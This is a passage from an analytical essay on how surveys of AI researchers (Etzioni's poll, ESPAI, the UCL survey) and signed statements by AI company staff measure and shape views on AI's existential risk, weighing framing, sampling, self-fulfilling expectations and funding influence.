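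Dafoe and Russell also pointed out that Etzioni had not asked the Fellows about danger. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, which did ask, more than half of the most-cited authors who replied gave at least a 15% chance that human-level machines would be bad or extremely bad for humanity. AI Impacts notes that Russell was himself one of the Fellows who had answered "more than 25 years", so Etzioni had counted someone well known for worrying about AI as evidence that experts weren't worried. Dafoe and Russell added that the same replies would have supported a headline saying that 75% of experts think superintelligence is inevitable. They also wrote that Etzioni's reasoning would imply that people should ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change.

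Dafoe and Russell were right about the inference. Etzioni could get from "more than 25 years" to "not a threat" only by assuming that dangers more than 25 years away don't matter, and he doesn't seem to have believed that. He told Inverse that malevolent AI was reasonable to think about over 50 or 100 years, though not urgent. His poll supports that more modest position fairly well, since hardly any Fellows expected superintelligence soon.

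Dafoe and Russell's own evidence of concern was thin, though. Only 29 of the most-cited authors had answered Müller and Bostrom's survey, so "more than half" could mean as few as 15 people. Etzioni had more respondents and a higher response rate, but his poll was about dates, which doesn't support the headline Dafoe and Russell cite, "No, Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". By 2019, when AI Impacts looked the article up, it had a milder title, "Most Experts Say AI Isn't as Much of a Threat as You Might Think", which the poll doesn't support either.

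As an attempt to set a norm, Etzioni's article was the opposite of Grace's argument. A worried researcher who believed it would have concluded that almost no one else who knew the field shared her concern. The "we" in the reply's title indicated that others did, but the reply came from only two people. The first ESPAI round provided much better evidence of concern than either side had offered, since respondents gave a median probability of 5% to an extremely bad outcome, but its results did not appear until 2017.

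### Whether a survey promotes what it asks about

Some researchers object to the questions about danger. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, says he read the 2023 ESPAI questions and declined to take part because he thought many of them took the perspective of people who expect AI to bring doom. Some questions told respondents to assume that someone will eventually build HLMI, which not every researcher accepts, and he argued that almost any answer to these could support alarming conclusions. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and later regretted it. He objected that the survey raised human extinction without specifying a mechanism, and that such vague talk distracts people from more urgent problems.

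Dietterich's complaint about assumptions is correct for questions that assume HLMI will arrive. Someone who thinks HLMI has a 20% chance of ever arriving, and a 10% chance of causing catastrophe if it does, puts the overall risk from HLMI at 2%. A headline that reports the 10% as the overall risk overstates that person's estimate fivefold. But ESPAI's three direct questions about extinction don't assume that HLMI will arrive. They refer only to "future AI advances" or to humans' inability to control future advanced systems, and the medians were still 5% or 10%.

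AI Impacts' other replies also deal with bias. Besides trying several wordings, the team had half of the respondents consider everyday dangers such as misinformation and inequality before any question gave extinction as an example. The invitation doesn't mention risk, and the word "extinction" doesn't appear until the third page of questions. These precautions make the survey less likely to exaggerate how worried researchers are, but they don't address the objection that it promotes its subject. Even if a question about extinction is perfectly balanced, thousands of researchers will learn from it that somebody considers extinction worth asking about, and newspapers will still write headlines about the answer. Leaving risk out of the invitation doesn't help, because researchers who object to such questions have to open the survey to find out that it includes them.

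Grace replies to this part of the objection that at least one survey should find out whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, without excluding every other subject. That is reasonable, but the survey could still have side effects.

In 2024 the team gave people who declined to take part a link where they could say why. Of the tens of thousands invited, 12 used it. Two of those said, among other reasons, that they expected such research to help campaigns for slower AI progress and to draw attention away from "systemic problems" towards more distant risks. Even if the 12 were typical, two out of 12 is compatible with a true share of anywhere from 2% to 48%. According to AI Impacts, a tiny informal poll suggested that about 10% of non-respondents might have declined because of their opinions, though Grace thinks this unlikely. If it were true, such people would make up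 8.5% of everyone invited. Suppose that none of them would have given a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, and that the other non-respondents resembled the respondents. Then about 35% of the field would give that answer, compared with 38% in the survey.

Sceptics who dislike the survey's influence add to it when they answer, because a larger number of respondents makes the headline more impressive. But if they refuse, the published results make the field look more worried than it is.

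A survey team can avoid suggesting a subject by letting respondents name their own. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) report on the UCL survey, in which more than 4,000 researchers answered an open question about what worried them most. They argue that surveys of predictions hide the diversity of researchers' views and exclude other ways of framing the subject. Existential risk was named by 3%, according to Intelligibberish's blog post on the results, *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026).

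The UCL team's own account for Responsible AI UK is titled *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* and adds "Our survey suggests not". This makes much the same mistake as Etzioni's headline. Someone who puts a 5% chance on extinction and is nearly certain that AI will spread misinformation can sensibly name misinformation as the greater worry. The open question avoids suggesting an answer to respondents, but it misses any worry they rank second. If every respondent had ranked extinction second, it would have recorded 0%. The UCL and ESPAI results can both be right, and Grace herself says that AI researchers commonly seem more concerned about issues other than extinction.

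Whom a survey invites also affects which concerns look normal. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, told Scientific American that ESPAI still omitted the leading conferences on AI and ethics. If authors at those conferences care more about present harms, inviting them would make that priority look more common.

Dietterich's conclusion is close to Grace's. He wants funders to pay for research that carefully assesses each risk and benefit, and she says the survey results are a reason for more dedicated analysis of the issues they raise. But he doubts that most respondents' guesses add anything to that work.

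### Expectations, money and effort

If surveys change what people discuss, they might also change what people fund and build. Sociologists have studied how expectations do this for other technologies. In *The Sociology of Expectations in Science and Technology* (2006), Borup, Brown, Konrad and van Lente treat expectations as helping to produce a technology, because they guide researchers' work, make it seem legitimate and attract investment.

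Harro van Lente, one of the four, had earlier described how a promise can turn into a requirement. Engineers announce that a technology will be able to do something. If enough funders and colleagues believe them, the engineers have to deliver, and their competitors have to keep up. Money and people move into the area, some of the promised results arrive, and supporters take them as proof that the promise was sound. A familiar example is Moore's law, the expectation that the number of transistors on a chip would double about every two years. Chipmakers assumed their rivals would keep to that schedule and planned their products accordingly, which helped make the expectation come true.

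A timeline could work in the same way. If ministers read that researchers give HLMI an even chance of arriving by 2047, and they fund AI research to avoid falling behind, HLMI may arrive sooner. A warning can have the opposite effect, since a government that takes it seriously may reduce the danger. In either case, the forecast would have influenced the outcome, so the outcome would no longer be an independent check on the forecast.

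Expectations may also become firmer as they spread. According to Tech Brew, the UCL team thinks its results support the hypothesis that "distance lends enchantment", a sociologists' phrase for how a technology looks more certain to people further from the research. A single year in a headline encourages this. A minister who reads only "2047" doesn't learn that ESPAI's respondents gave probabilities spread over decades and a much later date for the automation of jobs.

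There is no good evidence that timeline surveys have steered funding in this way. They do attract attention. AI Impacts says that the first ESPAI paper was the 16th most discussed paper in the world in 2017. Campaigners also use surveys in their plans. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a May 2026 proposal, describes a pledge under which researchers at seven leading AI companies would walk out once a trigger condition was met. The plan starts with a new survey and relies on earlier ones for the claim that researchers have safety concerns.

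The timing of commercial investment suggests that published surveys did not drive it. ESPAI's 50% date for HLMI was about 2060 in both 2016 and 2022, and between those rounds OpenAI built GPT-3 and most of what became ChatGPT. Its backers evidently did not wait for the average conference author to expect HLMI soon. The 2047 date became public in January 2024, more than a year after ChatGPT's release had given investors a much more vivid reason to invest.

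Surveys more plausibly affect spending to reduce AI's dangers, but this effect is hard to detect because funders also influence the surveys. AI Impacts has received money from Open Philanthropy and Effective Altruism Funds. Both promote effective altruism, a movement that aims to do the most good it can and treats AI as a threat to humanity's survival. If grants for AI safety rose after a survey, the funders' existing worries could explain both the grants and the survey. Grace says that funding for this work has been easy to find, so her team has little incentive to please anyone. That addresses the suspicion that funding biases the surveys, but it also suggests that the funders were worried before they saw the results. Records of a funder changing a decision after reading a survey would be much better evidence than a rise in grants.

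### Signed statements

Employees of AI companies have tried to change the discussion more directly. In July 2026, 1,171 of them signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns of a real risk that AI capabilities will accelerate beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. By September, *Pacing the Frontier* listed 1,386 signers.

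John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed the statement because it helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination. A signed statement can do this better than an anonymous survey. A researcher can learn from ESPAI that about half of her colleagues are worried, but not whether the one sitting opposite her is. If that colleague has signed, she knows that the colleague is worried, and the colleague knows that anyone can look up the signature. In the lunch example, s for this colleague is close to 100%.

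The statement measures opinion much less well than a survey does. It does not show how many employees saw it and chose not to sign, and it gave them no way to record disagreement. The number of signatures is also hard to interpret because the signers are named. An Anthropic employee whose chief executive has signed risks little by signing too, and may feel some pressure to do so. Someone at a company whose leaders disapprove may agree with the whole statement and still not sign. An anonymous survey largely avoids both problems.

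A thousand people can also agree on a text without agreeing on much else. Fortune (2026) described the statement's language as careful and slightly vague. The signers ask for tools that would make a slowdown possible, but not for a slowdown itself, and they give no date for when AI might automate AI research. Their personal comments differ a good deal. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of a "deadly race" towards an intelligence explosion. Jasjeet Sekhon, chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind, expected that people could capture the benefits of the coming explosion while managing its risks. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, supported the idea but warned that a bad implementation could make things worse. It is now common knowledge that all three want such tools, but readers can't tell from the statement how frightened any of them is.

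The signers' employers also have interests in the matter. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) lists the criticisms that followed within days: that the companies wanted rules that favoured them, that the signers were showing off their virtue or were naive about China, and that the industry was asking Washington to stop work it could stop itself. The newsletter found merit in all of them. Anonymous conference authors are less open to these suspicions, though ESPAI's critics have directed some of them at the survey's funders.

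One resignation may have done more to change the public discussion than either kind of document. On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on Twitter that he had left Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He added that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press to sound sensible but express fear in private. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reports that the warning prompted people at Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI to speak out. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano as saying he now saw a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

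This is what we would expect if people had been keeping quiet because they thought they were alone. But some may have already planned to speak and chosen a week when journalists were listening, and Christiano's "now" suggests that his view of the risk had changed as well as his willingness to state it. The surveys had also been reporting researchers' concern since 2017 without a similar response. Coxon's account of what colleagues say in private is one person's testimony, and the people who came forward to support it were presumably among the most worried. An anonymous survey of randomly chosen staff at the same companies would show how common such fears are among those who have said nothing.
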